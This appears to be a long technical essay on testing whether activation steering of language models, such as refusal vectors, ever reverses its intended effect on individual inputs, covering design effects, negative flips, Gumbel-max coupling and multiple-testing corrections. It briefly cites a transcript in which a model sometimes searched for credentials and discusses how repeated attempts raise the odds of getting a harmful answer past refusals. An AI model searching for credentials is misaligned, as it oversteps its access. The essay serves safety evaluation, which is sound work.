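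Prompt collections break the independence condition more often than any other. Many contain families of near-duplicates, such as one request reworded ten times or one template filled with ten different names. If steering reverses one member of a family, it will often reverse the others too, so ten results without a reversal are weaker evidence when they come from one family than when they come from unrelated requests. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that merging paraphrases and repeats reduced a test battery from 195 prompt identifiers to 75 distinct prompts.

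The usual correction divides the number of inputs by the design effect:

effective sample = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a family. If 1,000 requests form 100 families of ten, a modest correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9 and an effective sample of about 526. With perfect correlation the effective sample is 100, one for each family, and the upper limit after a clean test rises from 0.3% to 3%.

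Kaur cautions that the design effect only approximates the loss of precision, and advises against putting the effective sample into the exact formula. A beta-binomial model, which lets the defier rate vary between families, is more accurate. For the families with a correlation of 0.1, it gives an upper limit of about 0.43%. But a test that finds no defiers can't be used to estimate the correlation, because every outcome is the same. Rewordings that share a feature such as the answer letter, which affected steering in Tan and colleagues' experiments, could well reverse together. Without evidence to the contrary, the cautious choice is to count each family once.

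### Testing several strengths

A developer who plans to adjust the steering strength later needs to know the outcome at each strength. Running every input unsteered and at K increasing strengths gives each input a string of K + 1 outcomes, where 1 means the model refuses and 0 means it answers. With K = 3, a request that the model answers unsteered and at the weakest strength, but refuses at the two stronger ones, has the string 0, 0, 1, 1. There are 2^(K+1) possible strings.

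If more steering never removes the target behaviour, the string must be monotone, with all its zeros before any ones. The switch from zeros to ones can come at any of K + 2 places, including before the first outcome and after the last. With one strength, this leaves three of the four strata and rules out defiers. With three strengths, 5 of the 16 strings are monotone, and with ten strengths, 12 of 2,048 are.

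A weaker requirement is that no strength makes an input worse than it was unsteered. An input that starts at 1 must stay at 1, but one that starts at 0 may take any values afterward, which allows 2^K + 1 strings. The string 0, 1, 0 meets this requirement but fails the stricter one, because the request is never a defier compared with the unsteered model but is a defier for the change from the moderate strength to the high one. A developer who ships a single fixed strength can ignore such requests, but an operator who might raise the strength in an emergency can't. The same upper limit works for either requirement if every input that breaks the requirement counts as an event. If none of 1,000 independent inputs breaks it, the upper limit on the share of inputs that do is 0.3%.

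A test can find defiers relative to the unsteered model only if some inputs show the target behaviour without steering. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) took questions that a model had correctly answered "yes" and steered it towards "no" at ten strengths. If the target behaviour is answering "no", every question starts at 0, so none could be a defier relative to the unsteered model. The design suits the study's purpose of finding out whether the direction influences the answer, but it cannot test monotonicity against the unsteered model.

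Averages do not show these strings. Jalal-Kamali also added the clarifying-question vector at three strengths, and the share of test requests that drew a question rose from 40% unsteered to 50%, 60% and 86%. Here the target behaviour is asking a question, because adding the vector promotes it. At the highest strength the p-value was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which is 2 × (1/2)²³, the exact test's value when 23 inputs change, all in the same direction. The number of questions rose by exactly 23, from 20 to 43, so there were no defiers at that strength. The paper gives no such detail for the two weaker settings. A request that drew a question unsteered could have stopped drawing one at a weaker setting and drawn one again at the highest, and the averages would still have risen at every step.

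### Negative flips

Engineers who update models have been counting defiers since at least 2020, under the name "negative flips". Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined a negative flip as an item that the old model classifies correctly and the new one gets wrong. If the intervention is the update and the target behaviour is a correct answer, a negative flip is a defier, and the negative flip rate is the share of all items that are defiers. They trained the same image classifier twice from different random starting points. Both versions were right on 78.3% of the images but disagreed on 10.4%, and the researchers took this to mean about 5.2% negative flips with no change in accuracy.

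Yan and colleagues also trained for fewer negative flips by adding a term that rewards the new model for staying close to the old one, especially where the old one was right. In one comparison, this cut negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4% at almost the same error rate. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes how Xie and colleagues later wrote the ideal update as an optimisation problem in which the negative flip rate must be zero or at most a fixed limit. Requiring zero imposes monotonicity, but in practice they too relaxed the constraint into an extra training term.

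The rates for language models can be much higher. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared successive versions of open models with greedy decoding. On 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, moving from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised accuracy by 2.1 points, but the new model got 365 of the 1,245 questions wrong that the old one had answered correctly. Sheng and Lu report a flip rate of 29.3% because they divide by the old model's correct answers. Under Yan and colleagues' definition, which divides by all 3,000 questions, the rate is 12.2%. The accuracy gain implies that about 428 questions changed from wrong to right, which makes McNemar's statistic about 5, so the improvement is statistically significant.

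Compressing a model by storing its numbers at lower precision gives similar results. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that compression changed accuracy by no more than 2 points, while up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. That figure includes both compliers and defiers. The paper also counts them separately for Llama-2-70B, where one form of 4-bit compression changed 5% of the previously correct answers on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test. Answers were most likely to change when the model had only narrowly preferred its first choice to its second. Similarly, the inputs most at risk from steering are those with a small head start.

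We can't use these percentages to predict how many defiers a steering vector will have, because an update retrains the whole model and steering adds one vector. But Sheng and Lu tested the equivalent, for updates, of leaving steering off for likely defiers. They sent the 10% of questions that looked riskiest back to the old model. On programming problems, this repaired 29% of the negative flips between two versions of Gemma and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. On school mathematics problems, choosing questions with a similar signal repaired 27% of the flips between two versions of Qwen but lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, because it also sent back questions that only the new model could answer.

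## What a defier is when the model's output is random

Greedy decoding gives every input one outcome with steering and one without, but deployed chatbots mostly sample tokens at random. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) cites evidence that forcing a model to be deterministic makes it perform worse. A model that samples may refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. If the unsteered run refuses and the steered run answers, the steering vector may have made refusal less likely, or the two runs may have differed by chance. The definition of a defier used so far does not distinguish between these cases.

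### Two probabilities for every input

When outputs are random, the model shows the target behaviour on each input with some probability, which we call p₀ without steering and p₁ with steering. Both probabilities depend on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, so we hold these settings fixed.

An *input-level defier* is an input with p₁ < p₀. A *wrong-way pair* is one unsteered run that shows the behaviour matched with one steered run that doesn't. Under greedy decoding both probabilities are 0 or 1, so an input is an input-level defier exactly when its two runs form a wrong-way pair. If the target behaviour is searching for credentials, and steering makes the search rarer, then the Anthropic transcript on which a model sometimes searched and sometimes did not is an input-level defier.

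The change of definition matters a great deal for the multiple-choice results. If a model puts all its probability on two answers and samples at a temperature of 1, the score m fixes the probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

This increases with m, so every anti-steerable input is an input-level defier. The four invented inputs used earlier to distinguish falling scores from changed answers look quite different when the output is sampled.

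| m unsteered | m steered | Type under greedy decoding | p₀ | p₁ | Input-level defier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Always-taker | 0.95 | 0.73 | Yes |
| 1 | −1 | Defier | 0.73 | 0.27 | Yes |
| −1 | −3 | Never-taker | 0.27 | 0.05 | Yes |
| −1 | 1 | Complier | 0.27 | 0.73 | No |

A third of the inputs in Braun and colleagues' study were anti-steerable. If the model sampled between the two answers, all of these inputs would be input-level defiers, though the fall in probability might be tiny for many of them.

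### The pairing decides how many pairs go the wrong way

Suppose we match unsteered runs of one input with steered runs of the same input, using any rule we like. Let w be the share of pairs that go the wrong way and a the share in which both runs show the behaviour. Every unsteered run with the behaviour falls into one of these groups, so

p₀ = w + a

It follows that w cannot exceed p₀. A wrong-way pair also needs a steered run without the behaviour, so w cannot exceed 1 − p₁. And since a is at most p₁, w = p₀ − a is at least p₀ − p₁. Together these give the *Fréchet bounds* for one input:

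max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ w ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

If a model refuses a request with probability 0.5 unsteered and 0.6 steered, the share of wrong-way pairs, in which only the unsteered model refuses, can be anywhere from 0 to 0.4. Suppose each pair shares one random number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the unsteered model refuses when U is at most 0.5 and the steered model refuses when U is at most 0.6, the share is 0, because the steered model refuses whenever the unsteered one does. If the steered model instead refuses when U is above 0.4, it still refuses 60% of the time, but every pair with U at most 0.4 is a wrong-way pair, so the share is 0.4. If the two runs use separate random numbers, the share is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

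| Rule for pairing the runs | Both refuse | Only steered refuses | Only unsteered refuses (wrong way) | Neither refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold direction (monotone) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Separate random numbers (independent) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Opposite threshold direction | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

The model, the vector and the request are the same in all three rows. Each rule is a *coupling*, a joint distribution over two outcomes that leaves the distribution of each one unchanged (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*). More runs under one coupling give a more precise estimate of w for that coupling but provide no evidence about which coupling is right.

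Independent runs can produce wrong-way pairs even without steering. If a model refuses a request half the time and a developer adds a steering vector of zeros, a quarter of independent pairs will go the wrong way. So one wrong-way pair refutes monotonicity under greedy decoding, but it is very little evidence against it under sampling.

When p₁ is below p₀, some pairs go the wrong way under every coupling. If steering lowers the probability of refusal from 0.6 to 0.5, the share of such pairs is between 0.1 and 0.5. A long enough test will therefore detect an input-level defier however the random numbers are chosen.

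### Sharing randomness with the Gumbel-max method

A developer may try to make paired runs differ only in the steering vector by using the same random numbers in both. The usual way to do this is the Gumbel-max method, which picks a token in three steps.

1. For every token in the vocabulary, draw a number u evenly between 0 and 1 and turn it into noise, g = −log(−log u). This noise follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution.
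2. Add each token's noise to the logarithm of its probability.
3. Pick the token with the highest total.

Over many draws, each token's frequency matches its probability. To couple two runs, the developer adds the same noise to the steered and unsteered models' log-probabilities at each position.

Suppose the noise is 0.2 for the token that refuses and 0.4 for the token that answers. Without steering, both tokens have probability 0.5, whose logarithm is −0.69. Adding the noise gives totals of −0.49 and −0.29, so the model answers. Steering changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. With the same noise, the totals become −0.31 and −0.52, so the model refuses.

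PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, samples this way by default, according to *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025). An efficient implementation therefore only needs to run both models from the same random seed. Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at each position, which also lets them restart from the middle of a reply.

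Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, start from existing text and draw noise values that would have made the original model write it. They then reuse those values in an edited or steered model. A developer could apply this to logged replies even if nobody saved the seed, although the result still depends on assuming the Gumbel-max rule.

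### Counterfactual stability

Gumbel-max is one of many ways to turn random numbers into tokens, and others can pair outcomes with and without an intervention strangely. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example in which four outcomes divide a line from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths are their probabilities, and one random number picks a point on the line. An intervention leaves outcome 2 at a probability of 0.25 and lowers outcome 3 from 0.3 to 0.25. If the outcomes are in numerical order, every draw that gave outcome 2 before the intervention gives outcome 3 after it, even though outcome 3 has become less likely. If outcomes 3 and 4 swap places, the same draws give outcome 4 instead. Data on how often each outcome occurs cannot distinguish the two orderings.

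To rule out such results, they propose a condition called *counterfactual stability*. Let outcome i have probability pᵢ before the intervention and pᵢ′ after it. If a draw gave outcome i, the same draw may switch to outcome j only if j's probability grew by a larger factor:

pⱼ′ / pⱼ > pᵢ′ / pᵢ

Chatzi and colleagues illustrate it with two tokens, A and B, whose probabilities change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3. If a draw gave A under the original probabilities, it must also give A under the new ones.

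Gumbel-max satisfies the condition because the noise cancels. If token i won before the intervention and token j wins after it with the same noise, then

log pᵢ + gᵢ > log pⱼ + gⱼ

log pᵢ′ + gᵢ < log pⱼ′ + gⱼ

Subtracting the first line from the second removes both noise terms and leaves log(pᵢ′ / pᵢ) < log(pⱼ′ / pⱼ), which is the condition.

With only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity. Oberst and Sontag's proof starts from p₁ ≥ p₀. Subtracting p₀p₁ from both sides gives

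p₁(1 − p₀) ≥ p₀(1 − p₁)

and dividing by p₀(1 − p₀) gives

p₁ / p₀ ≥ (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)

The left side of the inequality is the factor by which steering changes the probability of the behaviour, and the right side is the factor for its absence. The left side is at least as large, so by stability, a draw that shows the behaviour unsteered must also show it when steered. For a steered draw without the behaviour, rearranging the same inequality gives (1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁) ≥ p₀ / p₁, so removing the vector cannot make the behaviour appear. Wrong-way pairs therefore have probability zero.

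### A clean result that the sampler guarantees

Suppose a developer asks a model to answer "yes" or "no" in one token, runs every question with and without steering from the same seeds, and finds no wrong-way pairs in a million runs. If p₁ is at least p₀ on every question, the proof above shows that this method could not have found such a pair, so the developer can't conclude from these runs that steering never turns a "yes" into a "no". With independent seeds, the same model and vector would produce wrong-way pairs at a rate of p₀(1 − p₁) on each question. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove both results for two models that choose between two tokens.

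On an input-level defier, the coupled test finds wrong-way pairs at a rate of exactly p₀ − p₁, the lowest rate any coupling allows. One such pair proves that p₁ is below p₀ on that question, and a long run with none suggests that any fall is small. The test therefore checks the sign of p₁ − p₀. It provides no evidence about what would have happened on an individual draw, because the developer's choice of sampler determines that. As Corvelo Benz and colleagues note, when the two possible answers are single tokens, an evaluator can read the probabilities straight from the model and skip the sampling.

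### Why the guarantee fails for whole replies

The proof requires exactly two outcomes, but a label such as "refusal" usually covers more than one token. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) illustrates the problem with an example in which a patient's outcome is bad, better or best. Treatment changes the probabilities from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Although treatment looks purely beneficial, stability allows a patient who would have been "better" untreated to be "bad" with treatment, because the probability of "better" falls by a third while the probability of "bad" stays the same.

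The same numbers could describe the first token of a reply, with "Sure" in place of "bad" and two ways to open a refusal, "Sorry" and "I", in place of the others. The total probability of a refusal is 0.8 with and without steering. Lorberbom and colleagues give a formula for how often both runs of a Gumbel-max pair pick the same token i, where pⱼ and qⱼ are token j's probabilities in the two runs:

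1 / (1 + Σ max(pⱼ/pᵢ, qⱼ/qᵢ)), summed over all other tokens j

The probability that both runs open with "Sure" is 1/5.5, or about 0.182. The steered model opens with "Sure" 20% of the time, so in about 1.8% of pairs the steered run opens with "Sure" and the unsteered run opens with a refusal. In those pairs, steering changes the outcome in the opposite direction from the one intended, even though p₁ equals p₀.

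Longer replies add another difficulty because each token changes the probabilities of later tokens. Suppose a reply opens with either "I" or "Here", and the next token determines whether it is a refusal.

| | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with "I" | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Refuses after "I" | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Refuses after "Here" | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **Refuses overall** | **0.5** | **0.6** |

Steering makes refusal more likely after either opening. But in a tenth of coupled pairs, the unsteered reply opens with "I" and the steered one with "Here". In those pairs, the probability of refusal is 0.8 without steering and 0.4 with it. Both runs share the same noise for the next token, so 40% of these pairs refuse only without steering, which makes them defiers. They are 4% of all pairs, even though the sampler is stable at every token. The overall refusal probabilities, 0.5 without steering and 0.6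 with it, are the same as in the earlier example, where a monotone coupling gave no defiers and independent runs gave 20%.

In real text, the runs have hundreds of chances to diverge. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, changed the name to Maeve in the first sentence, and regenerated the rest with the same noise. The two stories begin almost identically, but Lyra ends up alone and haunted by regret, while Maeve is reunited with a lost love. Ravfogel and colleagues tested edits inside the model, including linear steering towards honesty and between genders. They prompted the models with the first five words of Wikipedia sentences, unrelated to the purpose of the edits, and compared continuations of up to 25 tokens. Even steering changed the text considerably, because small differences in token choice accumulate. Neither study counted the pairs in which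 a yes-or-no label changed in the wrong direction.

### Other samplers would pair the runs differently

A deployed model uses a particular sampler, so there is a fact about what it would have written with the same seed. But that fact depends on an engineering choice that nobody made with this question in mind. A provider could change which runs count as wrong-way pairs by replacing the sampler, without changing the probability of any reply.

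Requiring stability does not settle the choice of rule either when there are more than two outcomes. Oberst and Sontag left open whether Gumbel-max was the only stable rule in that case, and Haugh and Singal showed that it is not. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that it is unique under a stronger assumption from the theory of choice, that each option has a fixed score plus independent noise from a common distribution. They defended the assumption mainly by precedent and acknowledged alternatives. With two outcomes, stability does settle the choice, because every stable rule gives the monotone pairing.

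We might also want a coupling that makes the two runs agree as often as possible. Lorberbom and colleagues prove that Gumbel-max does not always achieve this with three or more outcomes, and that no fixed rule can achieve it for every pair of distributions. Many systems also use top-k or top-p sampling, which discards unlikely tokens before drawing, and Chatzi and colleagues warn that the result may no longer be stable.

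Haugh and Singal prefer to compute bounds over all the mechanisms that fit the data. *A Counterfactual Analysis of the Dishonest Casino* (2024) shows that adding a stability or monotonicity constraint can make these bounds much tighter. But a developer looking for defiers can't use a bound that assumes monotonicity, because it assumes there are none.

### What coupled runs are good for

Coupling is much more useful for measuring the average effect. The average doesn't depend on the pairing, but the precision of its estimate does. For one input,

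variance of the difference = p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁) − 2 × covariance

If the paired runs are independent, their outcomes have a covariance of zero. In the example with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the difference between the outcomes then has a variance of 0.49. The monotone coupling reduces this to 0.09, so a developer would need less than a fifth as many pairs to estimate the effect on that request with the same precision.

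Corvelo Benz and colleagues measured the gain from coupling by comparing Llama models with one and three billion parameters on computer science questions from MMLU, sampling each answer with ten seeds. Coupled runs needed 40% fewer samples to reach the same error, and up to 75% fewer when the models were more alike. When the models were very different, their scores were almost uncorrelated and coupling gave no benefit. A steered model shares all its weights with the unsteered original, so coupling should help when steering is gentle. The study did not test this, and the gain would probably shrink as the steering vector gets stronger.

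In the same study, GPT-4o compared replies from six Llama models to 500 questions. With independent runs, an 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed copy of it tied for first place, but with coupled runs the original came first alone. A win rate is the share of pairs that favour one model, not an average of scores, so it depends on the coupling in the same way as a count of wrong-way pairs.

### Which definition to test

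The best argument for the input-level definition comes from Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*. A player must fire one of two guns after spinning the cylinder. The old gun kills with probability 1/6 and the new one with probability 1/7, so the player should obviously switch. But suppose the decision rule gives a death caused by switching twice the weight of a life saved by it. If the two guns are independent, switching kills a player who would have lived in 5 of 42 cases and saves one who would have died in 6 of 42. The score is

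0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21

and the rule rejects the safer gun. If the rule compares survival probabilities instead, the score is 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, and it recommends switching. A refusal vector that raised the probability of refusal from 5/6 to 6/7 on every harmful request would fail a draw-level safety rule in the same way.

Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast this with two antidotes for a snakebite. The first fails for the one-sixth of patients who have a genetic condition, and the second fails for the one-seventh who have an unrelated condition. The numbers are the same as before, but now switching to the second antidote kills particular people whom the first would have saved, and a doctor might reasonably give those deaths extra weight. Defiers under greedy decoding are like these patients, because something about the request makes steering have the opposite of its intended effect.

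A fixed random seed falls between the two cases. In another of their examples, a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and could instead lose those whose number is divisible by 7. The number determines which customers leave, but it is so arbitrary that Gelman and Mikhaeil think it could make sense to treat the outcome as random. A seed similarly fixes a model's output, which suggests averaging over seeds even when the software could replay them.

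Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, disagree. They prove that a decision-maker who cares about pairs of outcomes can still satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, whether or not the outcomes are random, provided that the preferences are over pairs rather than single outcomes. They also apply the roulette numbers to bail decisions. If 5/6 of defendants would avoid rearrest when released and 6/7 when given cash bail, and the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes it for 12%. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it might choose release. They also object that there is more than one way to average first and compare afterwards, and that under mild conditions averaging first removes the asymmetry that motivated the rule.

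Their proof rebuts the charge that caring about pairs is incoherent, but it doesn't establish which pairs a developer should care about. The 12% in the bail example comes from assuming independence and would change under a different assumption. There may be a fact about which defendants would have been rearrested, even if it is hard to discover, but for sampled tokens the developer can set the number anywhere within the Fréchet bounds. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), which develops a theory of counterfactuals without assuming determinism, also treats the two guns as independent. If that is the right model for sampled text, every input on which both models are uncertain produces wrong-way pairs, and hardly any steering vector could pass a draw-level test. The input-level definition is better to test because p₀ and p₁ don't depend on the pairing and a developer can estimate both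 from repeated runs.

This definition also works for repeated attempts. If someone sends a harmful request ten times, in separate conversations, they get at least one answer with probability 1 − p¹⁰, where p is the chance of refusal each time. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.95 cuts that probability from 65% to 40%. If p₁ is at least p₀, steering cannot help the user get an answer, no matter how many times they try.

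Taken literally, the definition counts an input as a defier even if its probability falls only from 0.9933 to 0.9926, so a useful test needs a threshold, chosen in advance, for how large a fall matters.

Whether an input is a defier also depends on where the input ends. In the example with two openings, suppose steering lowers the chance of opening with "I" to 0.1 instead of 0.4. Steering still makes refusal more likely after either opening, so the request followed by either opening is not a defier. But the overall chance of refusal falls from 0.5 to 0.45, so the request alone is a defier. For a user who sends the request, the overall probability is the relevant one, because steering also changes how likely each opening is.

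The definition is least satisfying for someone who receives a single reply. Suppose steering raises the chance of refusing a dangerous request from 0.9 to 0.95, and one of the 5% of replies that don't refuse leads to harm. The victim may want to know whether the unsteered model would have refused. It would never have refused under a monotone coupling, would have refused 90% of the time under independence, and would always have refused under the opposite coupling. The developer can show that steering made a harmful answer less likely, but can't determine from the two probabilities alone whether steering caused this one.

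## Telling real reversals from sampling noise and grading errors

A developer who samples replies has to estimate p₀ and p₁ from how often a judge found the target behaviour in a limited number of runs. Chance and judging mistakes can both produce wrong-way pairs on inputs where steering caused no reversal.

### Comparing the unsteered model with itself

If steering has no effect on a request that the model refuses half the time, 25% of independent pairs still go the wrong way. To measure this baseline on a whole test set, a developer can run the unsteered model twice on every input with different seeds and count the pairs in which only the first run shows the behaviour. For one input, the expected rates are

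unsteered against unsteered: p₀(1 − p₀)

unsteered against steered: p₀(1 − p₁)

and the second exceeds the first by p₀(p₀ − p₁). This excess is positive only if p₁ is below p₀. If the average excess over the test set is larger than chance would explain, at least one input must be an input-level defier.

An excess of wrong-way pairs over the control can reveal defiers, but the lack of an excess doesn't rule them out, because every input that steering helps makes the excess smaller. Suppose 100 requests each have a 0.5 probability of producing the target behavior without steering, and steering lowers ten of them to 0.3 and raises the other ninety to 0.6. Wrong-way pairs make up 25% of the control but only 21.5% of the steering test, even though a tenth of the requests are defiers.

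*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) used a different control, steering in random directions. The study steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours each and had another model score the replies for 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. Random directions changed scores by about 0.007, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for the median significant side effect. This control shows how the model responds to any disturbance of the same kind. The right baseline for counting defiers is a second unsteered run, which shows only the effect of chance, because an input that any disturbance would reverse is still a defier.

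### Testing one input at a time

Single-token answers need no sampling. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, measured steering by the difference in logits between two candidate words. Their vector shifted the choice between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" but had no significant effect on "apple" against "banana". A softmax over the logits for the whole vocabulary gives p₀ and p₁ for each input. If several tokens count as the target behaviour, p₀ and p₁ are the sums of those tokens' probabilities.

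Longer replies require repeated runs. With n runs in each condition, let p̂₀ and p̂₁ be the shares that show the behaviour. The null hypothesis is that p₁ is at least p₀, and the test statistic is

z = (p̂₀ − p̂₁) / √[p̂₀(1 − p̂₀)/n + p̂₁(1 − p̂₁)/n]

A value above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level, one-sided. (With few runs, or probabilities near 0 or 1, Fisher's exact test is safer.) For an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, the developer needs about

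n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

which is the one-sided version, for independent runs, of a formula that Kotawala gives for comparing two models. A fall from 0.6 to 0.5 takes 6.18 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 303 runs with steering and 303 without, for one request. Sharing random numbers between the runs can reduce this. A fall from 0.6 to 0.59 takes about 30,000 runs in each condition.

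If steering had no effect on any of 1,000 inputs, about 50 would still look like defiers when each is tested at the 5% level. Bonferroni's correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. It raises the threshold for z from 1.645 to 3.89 and the runs needed for each input from 303 to 1,098 per condition, or about 2.2 million replies for the whole test set. This correction suits a developer who wants to establish that there is at least one defier. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is more lenient, sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × rank / n, and flags every input up to that point. It keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs to 5%, so it is useful for producing a list of likely defiers to investigate.

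Both methods lose power when steering works well on most inputs. Zhao, Small and Su (2017), in *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative*, studied this problem in education, where a teaching method may help most schools but harm a few. In their example, two of 100 tests have a p-value of 0.001, and the other 98 have p-values near 1 because those effects are strongly in the right direction. Bonferroni multiplies 0.001 by 100 and gets 0.1, which is not significant. They propose keeping only the p-values below a threshold such as 0.5, dividing each by the threshold, and correcting for the number left. That gives 0.001 / 0.5 × 2 = 0.004. The division is necessary to account for selecting the small p-values. The basic method requires independent tests and a threshold fixed in advance.

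Ong and colleagues generated 20 replies per prompt, four at each of five steering strengths, and fitted a slope for each prompt. They averaged the slopes over up to 96 prompts before testing for significance with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, so their significant results are about average effects. The slopes for single prompts could show reversals, but 20 replies would be enough to detect only large ones.

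### Testing groups of inputs

A developer can save runs by pooling inputs that share a feature, such as the topic of the request or the letter of the right answer. If the average effect in a group is negative, the group must contain at least one input-level defier. Medical researchers have long asked whether a treatment helps one group of patients and harms another, a pattern they call a qualitative interaction. According to *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* (Hudson and Shojaie, 2020), the most widely used test for this is Gail and Simon's, published in 1985.

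Its null hypothesis is that the effects in all k groups are zero or positive, or that all are zero or negative. Let dⱼ be the estimated effect in group j and sⱼ its standard error. The test computes two sums,

Q⁺ = Σ (dⱼ/sⱼ)² over groups with a positive estimate

Q⁻ = Σ (dⱼ/sⱼ)² over groups with a negative estimate

and takes the smaller of the two as its statistic, T. A large T requires strong evidence in both directions. Here is an invented example with four kinds of harmful request.

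| Topic | Change in refusal rate (points) | Standard error | (d/s)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | +12 | 3 | 16.0 |
| Fraud | +8 | 3 | 7.1 |
| Hacking | +5 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Drugs | −7.5 | 3 | 6.25 |

Q⁺ is 25.9 and Q⁻ is 6.25, so T is 6.25. The p-value comes from the hardest case that the null hypothesis allows, in which one group has a huge positive effect and the others have none. Each of the other k − 1 estimates is then equally likely to fall on either side of zero, and if h of them come out negative, Q⁻ follows a chi-squared distribution with h degrees of freedom:

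p = Σ C(k − 1, h) × (1/2)ᵏ⁻¹ × P(χ²ₕ > T), summed over h from 1 to k − 1

where C(k − 1, h) is the number of ways to choose h groups out of k − 1. For the example, p is 0.034, so the developer can reject the hypothesis that the effects all point the same way. With two groups, the formula reduces to half the tail of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, as Hudson and Shojaie show.

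A vector that made the model refuse less in every group would pass this test, because the null hypothesis allows all the effects to be negative. One-sided tests on each group would detect the drop. The test can also miss defiers inside a group whose average effect is positive. For example, if the vector reduced refusals of drug requests only when they were written in French, a developer who grouped requests by topic might not notice.

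The formula assumes uncorrelated estimates, which is reasonable when each group contains different inputs. The assumption fails when a developer compares several strengths on the same inputs, because every estimate then uses the same unsteered runs. *Testing Sign Agreement* (Kim, 2026) provides tests for any fixed number of effects with correlated estimates, and applies them to laws that let one spouse divorce without the other's consent. The tests reject the hypothesis that the effect on divorce rates kept the same sign over eight periods after the reform. Kim also proves that one earlier resampling method can reject a true null hypothesis too often, however large the sample.

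Developers should choose the test before seeing the results. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) reports a p-value of 0.0877 from Gail and Simon's test and 0.0403 from a method by Zhao and colleagues, both on data that Gail and Simon had analysed. Someone who chose between the tests afterwards could report either a significant or a non-significant result at the 5% level.

### What a developer can claim when no test finds a defier

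With 20 runs in each condition, the one-sided test detects a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 only about 16% of the time. A developer who finds nothing significant has therefore learned very little, because a badly designed test can easily produce a clean result.

More runs don't fully solve this. If steering clearly raises the probability on an input, a test can show that the input is not a defier. But steering leaves many inputs almost unchanged, and no finite number of runs can distinguish p₁ equal to p₀ from p₁ slightly below p₀. Hudson and Shojaie describe a similar difficulty in showing that an effect is exactly zero, and test a less exact claim instead.

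The usual solution is an equivalence margin, δ, which is the largest fall that the developer is willing to ignore. The null hypothesis becomes that steering lowers the probability by δ or more. The developer rejects it if

p̂₀ − p̂₁ + 1.645 × standard error < δ

and can then state, for example, that steering lowers the chance of refusing this request by less than 5 points. (Because only a fall matters here, medical statisticians would call this a non-inferiority test.) If the true probability is 0.6 in both conditions, an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 5 points takes 1,188 runs per condition.

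To claim that all 1,000 inputs are within the margin, the developer needs every one of them to pass at the 5% level, with no correction for multiple testing. If even one input exceeds the margin, that input has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the whole set does too. However, a harmless vector can easily fail this test. If each input has an 80% chance of passing, at least one will almost certainly fail. For an 80% chance that all 1,000 pass, each input needs about 5,100 runs per condition, or about 10 million replies in total.

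The right margin depends on the starting probability of refusal. Someone who sends a harmful request ten times will almost surely get an answer whether the chance of refusal each time is 0.55 or 0.50, but a fall from 0.95 to 0.90 makes an answer much more likely. When refusal is nearly certain, a margin on the ratio of failure rates, (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀), would be more informative than one in percentage points.

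### Variation at temperature zero

Outputs can vary even under greedy decoding because computers round the result of every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Servers process requests in batches, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the order of additions on a GPU depends on the batch size. A request can therefore get slightly different logits depending on how busy the server is. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

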